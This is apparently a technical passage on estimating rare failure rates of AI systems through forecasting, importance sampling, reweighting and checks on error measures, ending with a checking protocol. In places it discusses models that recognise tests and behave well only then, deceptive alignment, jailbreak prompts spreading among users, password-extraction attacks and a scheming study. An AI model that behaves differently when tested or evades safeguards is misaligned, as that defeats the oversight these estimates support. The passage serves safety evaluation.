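The forecast is too low if the test lacks the most dangerous kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested eleven models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that an answer began with an offensive word. The straight-line method underestimated the highest such probability for all eleven models.

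Schwarzer and Niekum separate the error into several parts. Even if the true tail is a straight line, the ten highest scores vary from test to test, and the usual way of plotting them tends to make the forecast too high. If the tail bends, the forecast is too high or too low, depending on the direction of the bend. The forecast is also too low if the test lacks a rare, risky kind of query. These last two errors depend on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to reduce them.

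Each training step randomly divides a set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. The algorithm uses the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. These adjustments could make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained on a fixed split without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a risk.

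They tested it on a game in which users try to make a language model reveal a secret password. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong automated attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Their training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to keep the password safe reduced it by a factor of less than 6, although both kinds of training lowered the highest risk by about 40 orders of magnitude.

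On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, but all 40 came from the same source as the training prompts. The training also needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare, risky kinds, so it can't be expected to help with a kind of attack that nobody has collected.

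Schwarzer and Niekum prefer forecasting to importance sampling partly because deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even in a test. That concern applies more to an agent with access to real systems than to a model that writes text for a grader.

### When the traffic changes

All of these methods estimate risk under a particular input distribution. An estimate that is unbiased for the test distribution can still be wrong in deployment, where p(x), the probability that input x arrives, or r(x), its risk of failure, may differ.

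Suppose one class of queries fails once in 1,000 uses and all others fail once in a million. If the class makes up 1% of traffic, the failure rate is

0.01 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If the class grows to 5% of traffic, the rate becomes

0.05 × 10⁻³ + 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

When the traffic changes, the expected number of failures in a billion uses rises from about 11,000 to 51,000, even though the system is the same. A perfect estimate of the failure rate on the old traffic would be too low by a factor of 4.6 for the new traffic, which is far more than the sampling error of a good test.

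Reweighting can repair this without new test runs. The tester multiplies each result from the class by 5 (5% divided by 1%) and every other result by 0.96 (95% divided by 99%). The tester needs three things:

- enough test cases from the class to measure its failure rate
- a record of which test cases belong to the class
- the share of the class in current traffic, for example from a labelled random sample of logged queries

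Estimating the class's 5% share from a sample of 1,000 queries would give a relative error of about 14%. This would add nearly the same relative error to the estimated failure rate, because the class causes 98% of the failures.

Reweighting fails if the test included few cases from the class. With 100 test cases from the class and no failures, the tester can rule out only failure rates above 3%. If the class then grew to 5% of traffic, it could contribute up to 0.0015 to the overall rate, about 140 times the original estimate. If the test included no cases from the class, there would be no results to reweight.

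It also assumes that the queries within each class stay the same. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can greatly change a query's risk. After Grok-3 reworded one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19. A tester who sorted queries by topic would put both versions in the same class. Finer classes would separate them, but each class would then need its own test cases and an estimate of its share of the traffic.

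There are no logs before release. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a beta test can partly correct for differences between test queries and real ones, but not for changes over time. A tester can still report the failure rate as a function of the class's share of traffic. In the example, the rate stays below 2 × 10⁻⁵ until that share reaches about 1.9%, so the operator can monitor the share against that threshold.

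Test inputs can closely match real inputs by general measures of similarity and still give a misleading failure rate. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have very different highest risks. The same is true of failure rates. Suppose a system fails once in a billion uses. If a new kind of query that always fails replaces one query in a million, the failure rate becomes about 1,000 times higher. A comparison of 10,000 old queries with 10,000 new ones would almost certainly miss the change.

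### Users who adapt and try again

Traffic can also change because of the failures themselves. If a user finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, others may copy it. Suppose the model fails on this prompt half the time, and the prompt spreads until it makes up 0.1% of traffic. It then adds 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure rate, about 45 times the original rate in the traffic example.

A tester can't predict from past data which prompt people will discover. Once that prompt appears in the logs, the tester can measure its share of inputs and its failure rate, then reweight the estimate. Jones and colleagues restrict their forecasts of misuse to attackers who don't adapt. Wang and colleagues make the share of attackers an explicit setting, so a tester can update the failure rate when that share changes. A new kind of attack still requires new labelled data.

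A tester may measure failures per query when the concern is failures per user, and a user can try the same query many times. If a query has a 0.1% chance of failing on each independent try, 100 tries give a 9.5% chance of at least one failure. The average rate across queries isn't enough for this calculation. If one query in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do, the average is also 0.1%, but a user who picks one query at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

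The tester therefore needs the distribution of r(x) and data on how often users retry each kind of query. Someone who wants a harmful answer may keep trying until they get one, so the tester can't treat the number of tries in successful users' logs as fixed. If users change the wording between tries, the calculation must also include the risk of each new version.

### Correlated failures and multi-step agents

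Reweighting can give the correct average failure rate but provide little information about how many failures will happen together. Suppose a million uses come from 1,000 prompt templates, each used 1,000 times. Each template has a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, and a faulty template fails every time. The expected number of failures is one, but there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of at least 1,000.

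To estimate the size of such clusters, the tester needs data on which uses share a template, a model version or a software tool. Drawing each case separately can't provide this data, so the tester has to draw whole groups of related uses, or record the shared parts in the logs and simulate the groups.

For an agent, the relevant failure rate may be per task, and a task can involve hundreds of steps. If each step independently fails with probability 10⁻⁵, a task of 1,000 steps has about a 1% chance of at least one failure. However, the steps are rarely independent, because the agent's earlier actions affect what it encounters later.

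Suppose an agent enters an unusual state in one task in 1,000, perhaps by misreading an error message. Each step in that state has a 1% chance of causing serious damage, and steps elsewhere have none. Over 100 steps in that state, the agent has a 63% chance of causing damage, so the rate across all tasks is about 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ per task. A test that starts every case from a normal history would find no failures.

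OpenAI's large-scale count of misaligned behaviour in Codex tasks had a related limitation. It kept the earlier conversation fixed and replayed only the final turn, so the results apply to those conversations. GPT-6 Astra might have reached different situations if it had carried out the whole task. If the recorded histories included all the relevant situations, a tester could reweight them to match how often the new agent reaches each one. Those frequencies depend on the agent's own behaviour, so the tester would have to get them from full runs.

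### Systems that behave differently under test

If the system responds differently in a test than in deployment, r(x) is wrong and changing the weights on p(x) can't correct it. Errors in simulated tyres or cameras cause this problem, and so can a language model's ability to recognise tests. If a model recognises 90% of test cases and never fails on them, but fails at its normal rate on the rest, the measured rate will be a tenth of the real one. If it recognises every test case, the measured rate will be zero.

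Reweighting would help only if the tester could identify the cases the model took to be real and those cases covered everything that matters. A model's written reasoning may contain remarks about being tested, but their absence doesn't prove the model believed the situation was real. Monitoring the model in ordinary use would give more direct evidence, though a rare failure might then appear only after it had done harm.

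Wu and Hilton suggest another approach for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model looks for signs of whether it is in training and behaves well only when it is. A tester would build an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real-world input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under that distribution. The tester would have to define catastrophe so strictly that the model couldn't meet the definition by accident, because harmless accidents could otherwise outnumber the failures the tester is looking for.

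Wu and Hilton present this as a reason to develop better methods, but did not test it. The probabilities could be extremely small. If the model accepts one in a trillion inputs from the wide distribution as real and acts catastrophically on 1% of those, the tester has to detect a rate of 10⁻¹⁴. The rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments were 100,000 times more common.

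## How the estimates are checked

A failure rate of 10⁻¹⁴ is far too small to confirm by counting, and so are many of the other rates that these methods are meant to estimate. Testers have to rely on indirect checks, which address four separate questions:

- Does the code compute the intended estimate?
- Is the estimator accurate on events with known probabilities?
- Do its 95% intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time?
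- Does the rate hold for the system in use?

Parulekar and Liu found a coding error in the public code for QLD, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining parts of a model's activations. A tolerance meant to allow tiny violations of a constraint instead rejected valid solutions near the boundary. Correcting the error improved QLD's results. Two simple tests catch many errors in importance-sampling code. If the tester sets the proposal equal to the target distribution, every weight must be exactly 1. On a problem with an exact answer, such as the random walk with a failure rate of 1/1023, the code must return that answer to within sampling error.

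More runs of the same simulator or model can't answer the last question, as the unconfirmed failure rates of simulated vehicles and aircraft show.

### Reference values

To measure an estimator's accuracy, a tester needs a reference value from an independent method. The usual method is to count events in a very large sample, but this works only for moderately rare events. Wu and Hilton's counts from 2³² inputs have a relative error of about 5% at a probability of 10⁻⁷, about 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 48% at 10⁻⁹.

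This noise makes it hard to rank methods. GA-AMLS beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third, using a score that treats overestimates and underestimates alike. But GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently when Parulekar and Liu removed the target tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences. This may be partly because GA-AMLS does best on the rarest events, but those events also have the least reliable references.

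The *first-hit identity* gives much more precise references for one kind of event. Yang and colleagues use it to calculate the probability μ that a chosen token v appears at least once in an output of L tokens. If v appears at all, it appears for the first time at exactly one position, so

μ = Σ P(v appears for the first time at position t), summed over t = 1, …, L

Given the text before position t, the model draws v next with probability p(v | y₁, …, y_{t−1}), which it has to compute anyway. Averaging over the earlier text gives

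μ = E[ Σ p(v | y₁, …, y_{t−1}) · 1(v has not appeared before t) ]

Each ordinary run therefore contributes the sum inside the brackets instead of a 0 or a 1. If v has probabilities of 2, 5 and 1 in a billion at the three positions of a short output, the run contributes 8 × 10⁻⁹, even though v almost certainly doesn't appear in it. The same runs give a reference value for every token in the vocabulary.

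The identity also helps with events that require three words. The first two must appear in the run, but the probability of the last one can replace its random draw. The identity doesn't apply to the profanity classifier, so its references come from counting. The table shows the reference for the rarest event of each kind.

| Event | Probability | Runs | Relative error of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
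| One token, GPT-2 Small, 50-token outputs | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,024,000 | 0.74% |
| One token, Gemma-2, 10-token outputs | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1,024,000 | 1.32% |
| Three words in a set order, GPT-2 Small | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 512,000 | 7.2% |
| Three words in any order, GPT-2 Small | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 512,000 | 9.2% |
| Profanity score above 0.999, GPT-2 Small, 10-token outputs | 8.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 512,000 | 15% |
| Profanity score above 0.999, Gemma-2, 10-token outputs | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 512,000 | 18% |

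Matching the precision in the first row by counting would take about 4.6 trillion runs. In the 1,024,000 runs that Yang and colleagues used, that token was expected to appear 0.004 times.

Reference values become less precise as the test events become more like real failures. An agent can delete important data through many commands and in many situations, and no simple sum of token probabilities covers them all. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that realistic failures lack reference values precise enough to test an estimator. Good results on single tokens show that an estimator can work at a probability of 10⁻⁹, but it may still miss some of the ways an agent can delete data.

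### Measures of error

A common measure of error is the relative mean squared error, the average of (μ̂/μ − 1)² over repeated tests. An estimate of 10μ adds 81 to the sum and an estimate of 100μ adds 9,801, but no underestimate can add more than 1. Rare, enormous overestimates therefore dominate the average, and a limited number of repeats will usually miss them. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the estimates for a token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ were widely scattered and mostly too low. That token had the worst estimates of any in the comparison but the largest apparent improvement over counting.

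The accuracy of the estimates is measured by the *quantile log error*, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|, where μ̂ is the estimate and μ is the true rate. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the true rate. An estimate of zero has infinite error. The measure ignores how large the errors are in the worst 5% of tests.

Parulekar and Liu propose the *Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss*, which lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. For a single event it is

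μ^(α−2) · ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = μ to t = μ̂

With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has almost the same loss as one ten times too high. A larger α penalises the underestimate more. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the loss that Wu and Hilton used.

The table compares the measures on five imaginary methods, each repeated 100 times on an event with a true rate of one in a million. The SPB columns use the values of ε from the main experiments, 3.5 × 10⁻¹² for α = 1.5 and 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ for α = 2.

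| Estimates in 100 tests | Relative mean squared error | Quantile log error | SPB, α = 1.5 | SPB, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| All 20 times too high | 361 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 99 exact, 1 that is 100 times too high | 98 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 96 exact, 4 zeros | 0.04 | 0 | 43 | 120,000 |
| All zero | 1 | Infinite | 1,065 | 3.0 million |

A method that always returns zero scores better on relative mean squared error than one that is exact 99 times out of 100. The quantile log error corrects this, but it can give a perfect score to a method that returns zero in 4% of tests. The SPB loss penalises those zeros heavily, although the size of the penalty depends on ε and on the event's probability. With α = 1.5 and the same ε, the penalty for a zero estimate is 1,065 for an event with probability 10⁻⁶ but only 30 for one with probability 10⁻⁹. An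 optional setting gives rarer events more weight.

The first two rows swap ranks when α rises from 1.5 to 2, and the same reversal occurs with real methods. On the one-layer model at α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had an average loss of 17 and QLD had 67. At α = 2, GA-AMLS had a loss of 670 and QLD had 8, because QLD tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. A tester should choose α before seeing the results, since the choice can determine which method has the lower loss.

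### Diagnostics from the test's own draws

For a real failure there is usually no reference value, so testers look for warning signs in the draws themselves. These signs can be reassuring when the estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a system has two kinds of failure, A with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷, for a total rate of one in a million. The proposal produces A in half of its draws, with moderately uneven weights (the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5), but produces B only once in ten million draws. A typical test of 1,000 draws gives these results:

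| Diagnostic | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Failures drawn | 500 |
| Effective sample size of the failures | 390 |
| Largest weight as a share of the total | 0.8% |
| Estimated failure rate | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Every diagnostic looks normal, but the estimate is less than half the true rate. The interval contains the true rate in only about one test in 10,000, when B appears and makes the interval extremely wide. The true relative error is about 6,000%, but the relative error calculated from the draws is 4%.

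No diagnostic computed from these draws could solve the problem. Suppose a second system is identical except that it gives a safe answer wherever the first would produce B. Unless B appears, the two systems produce the same draws with the same weights, so every diagnostic gives the same result for both. The chance that B appears in N draws is at most N · q(B), or one in 10,000 in this example. Diagnostics can therefore expose a bad proposal but can't confirm that a proposal is good.

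Repeated runs of a test can agree closely even when their estimates are inaccurate. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets. Within each combination of model and input distribution, the typical run-to-run standard deviation was at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, but the average error varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, so agreement among the five estimates for a token was almost no evidence that they were accurate.

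Checks on a Markov chain can be equally misleading. Parulekar and Liu found that the chains in GA-AMLS accepted about the intended share of proposed moves, even in runs with severe underestimates. In the runs they examined, scores became nearly independent after about 10 steps, far fewer than the 900 steps the chains took per level. The Gelman–Rubin diagnostic compares the variation between several chains with the variation within each one. Yang and colleagues point out that chains can pass it without reaching the event, because they all explore the same safe region.

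A tester learns more by changing an assumption than by repeating the run. GA-AMLS usually assumes that activations follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Under that assumption, the estimate for random hexadecimal strings was at least 1,000 times too low for one of 12 target tokens. With a normal distribution instead, 11 of the 12 estimates were that low. Even without reference values, a tester could see the estimates drop sharply and conclude that they depended on the assumed tails.

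Agreement between estimates from different proposals is useful evidence only if the proposals find failures in different ways. Two altered models trained with the same surrogate could both miss B and still give similar estimates. In the same way, reweighting and extrapolation both gave estimates that were far too low on one of the coding tasks.

Failures found elsewhere give a stronger test of coverage. If the tester can calculate p(x) and q(x) for any case, they can compute the weight of a failure from a red-teaming exercise or an incident report, even if the proposal never drew it. In the example, failures of kind A have weights of about 8 × 10⁻⁷. If all failures of kind B share the same ratio of p to q, each has a weight of 6, more than seven million times larger. One known example of B would therefore reveal the problem, but this check can't detect kinds of failure that nobody has found.

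### How many draws are enough

Theory can say how many draws a given proposal needs. Dividing the importance-sampling estimate by μ turns it into an average of the ratios p_F(x)/q(x), where p_F is the target distribution conditioned on failure. The correct value of this average is 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that such an average becomes accurate at roughly

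N = e^D, where D = Σ p_F(x) · ln(p_F(x)/q(x))

With far fewer draws, the estimate is usually much too low. This D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_F from the proposal.

An estimate can be accurate in most tests with far fewer draws than it takes to make its variance small. Suppose that every run fails and that the log-weights are normally distributed with a variance of 100, as in the earlier calculation for 10,000-step trajectories. Then D is 50, and accuracy in most tests takes about e^D, or 5 × 10²¹, draws. Making the variance small would take around e^100, or 2.7 × 10⁴³, draws. Both numbers are far too large to be feasible, but when the weights are less uneven, the difference can determine whether a test is practical.

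The rule works only if ln(p_F/q) is close to D for most failures. In the example with A and B, the logarithm is near 0 for A and near 16 for B, while D, the average, is about 9.3. Under the rule, 11,000 draws would be enough, but B appears only once in ten million draws.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that a common stopping rule, drawing samples until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance, is unreliable. The rule is likely to be satisfied by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, even if the proposal is very poor. They suggest monitoring the largest weight's share of the total instead. This detects many bad proposals, but it does not detect the one in the example, where the share was 0.8%.

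*Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2017) gives an upper limit on the error of the self-normalised estimator. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4ρ/N, where N is the number of draws and ρ is the average squared weight under the proposal when the weights average 1. The limit is on the absolute error, so it is of little help with rare failures. Using it to guarantee an error of 10% at a failure rate of one in a million would take at least 4 × 10¹⁴ draws even if all the weights were equal, while counting failures directly needs only 100 million.

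The tester cannot use either result to certify a proposal, because D and ρ, like χ², are hardest to estimate from a batch when coverage is poor.

### Errors in the failure label

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. In practice, a classifier or another language model often judges the outputs, and its mistakes may outnumber the failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one safe output in 10,000. In ten million ordinary runs, it will flag about 10 real failures and 1,000 safe outputs. The judge therefore flags about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ of all outputs, which is about 100 times the true failure rate.

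If f is the judge's false-positive rate and s is the share of failures it catches, the tester can in principle recover the failure rate from

μ = (share flagged − f)/(s − f)

But if the tester knows f only to within 10%, the estimate of μ can lie anywhere from −9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Estimating μ to within 10% requires knowing f to within 0.1%, which takes about a million observed false flags and ten billion labelled safe outputs. It is much easier to have people recheck the 1,010 flagged outputs.

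Importance sampling doesn't remove this bias. With raw labels, the weighted average estimates the probability that the judge flags an ordinary output, which is still 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling does change how the error appears in individual tests.

Suppose half of the proposal's draws are failures, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the other half are safe outputs, each with a weight of 2. In a test of 1,000 draws, the judge has a 95% chance of flagging none of the 500 safe outputs, and the estimate is then close to the true rate. In the other 5% of tests, a false flag with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to at least 0.002, about 2,000 times the true rate.

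The large weight makes such an error easy to find. A tester can have people recheck every flagged output with a weight above a threshold c, fixed in advance. The remaining false flags add at most c times the share of draws that the judge wrongly flags to the estimate. With c = 0.001 and a share of one in 10,000, they add at most 10⁻⁷, or 10% of μ. Unlike discarding a case for its large weight, correcting a wrong label doesn't bias the estimate.

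The judge's false-positive rate on ordinary outputs may not hold for an altered model, which may produce many more near misses. The tester therefore has to measure this rate on the altered model's outputs.

Missed failures bias the estimate in the other direction. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the average estimate is 20% too low, and more draws won't correct it. But because the proposal makes failures more common, people can measure this error. Among 1,000 draws from the proposal above, the judge would miss about 100 of the 500 failures, and people would find them by reading the 600 unflagged outputs. Finding 100 missed failures among ordinary outputs would require reading about 500 million.

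A fixed rule, such as the parser that Reichherzer and colleagues used for the token comparison, labels a given output the same way every time. The tester still has to check that the rule captures the harm they care about.

### Use by developers and regulators

Reichherzer and colleagues describe developers' reliance on counting as brute force. They cite OpenAI's system cards and a 2025 study of scheming by Schoen and colleagues. One of the study's evaluations found no misgrading by a version of o4-mini in 2,800 rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, this rules out misgrading rates above about 0.11% at 95% confidence.

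Of the methods discussed so far, Moss and colleagues' method for runway detection is the closest to regulatory use. They report that it supplemented FAA certification work, but this doesn't show that the FAA would accept an estimated failure rate as sufficient evidence. Parulekar and Liu state that GA-AMLS is not a formal method of safety certification, and they recommend combining its estimates with tests on real inputs and an analysis of the particular deployment.

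Counting failures is much less efficient than importance sampling, but it gives anyone who has to approve a system an upper limit that requires only independent draws from the right input process and correct labels. An importance-sampling estimate depends on an assumption about which failures its proposal distribution can reach, and the test's own draws can't confirm that assumption.

### A checking protocol

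The evidence supports the following procedure for a tester who wants to estimate a rare failure rate:

1. Fix the failure criterion, the input process, the unit and the number of final draws in advance. Choose the error measure at the same time.
2. Test the code with the proposal set equal to the target, then on a problem with an exact answer. Recompute some of the weights with separately written code.
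3. Run the whole method 200 times on events with precise reference values, at several rates down to the one of interest. Include an event that can happen in two unrelated ways. If the 95% intervals are honest, about 184 to 196 of them should contain the reference value.
4. Find a version of the system in which the real failure is common enough to count, such as an earlier model, and compare the estimate with the count.
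5. Collect known failures from red-teaming, incidents and other search methods, and calculate their weights under the proposal. If any weight is far larger than those in the pilot draws, add a proposal aimed at that kind of failure.
6. Draw a fresh batch for the estimate. Have people recheck the flagged outputs with large weights and a random sample of the unflagged ones.
7. Count failures in as many ordinary runs as the budget allows. If the estimate is one in a million, two or more failures in 100,000 independent runs would be strong evidence that it is too low, since the chance of that result would be only 0.5%.
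8. Report the estimate together with the upper limit from the count, the judge's measured error rates and the kinds of failure that the proposal covers. For a language model with a fixed prompt, also add up the exact probabilities of all the distinct failing outputs found. The true rate can't be lower than that sum.
9. After release, compare current traffic with the assumed input process, reweight the results when it changes, and repeat step 5 whenever someone reports a new kind of failure.
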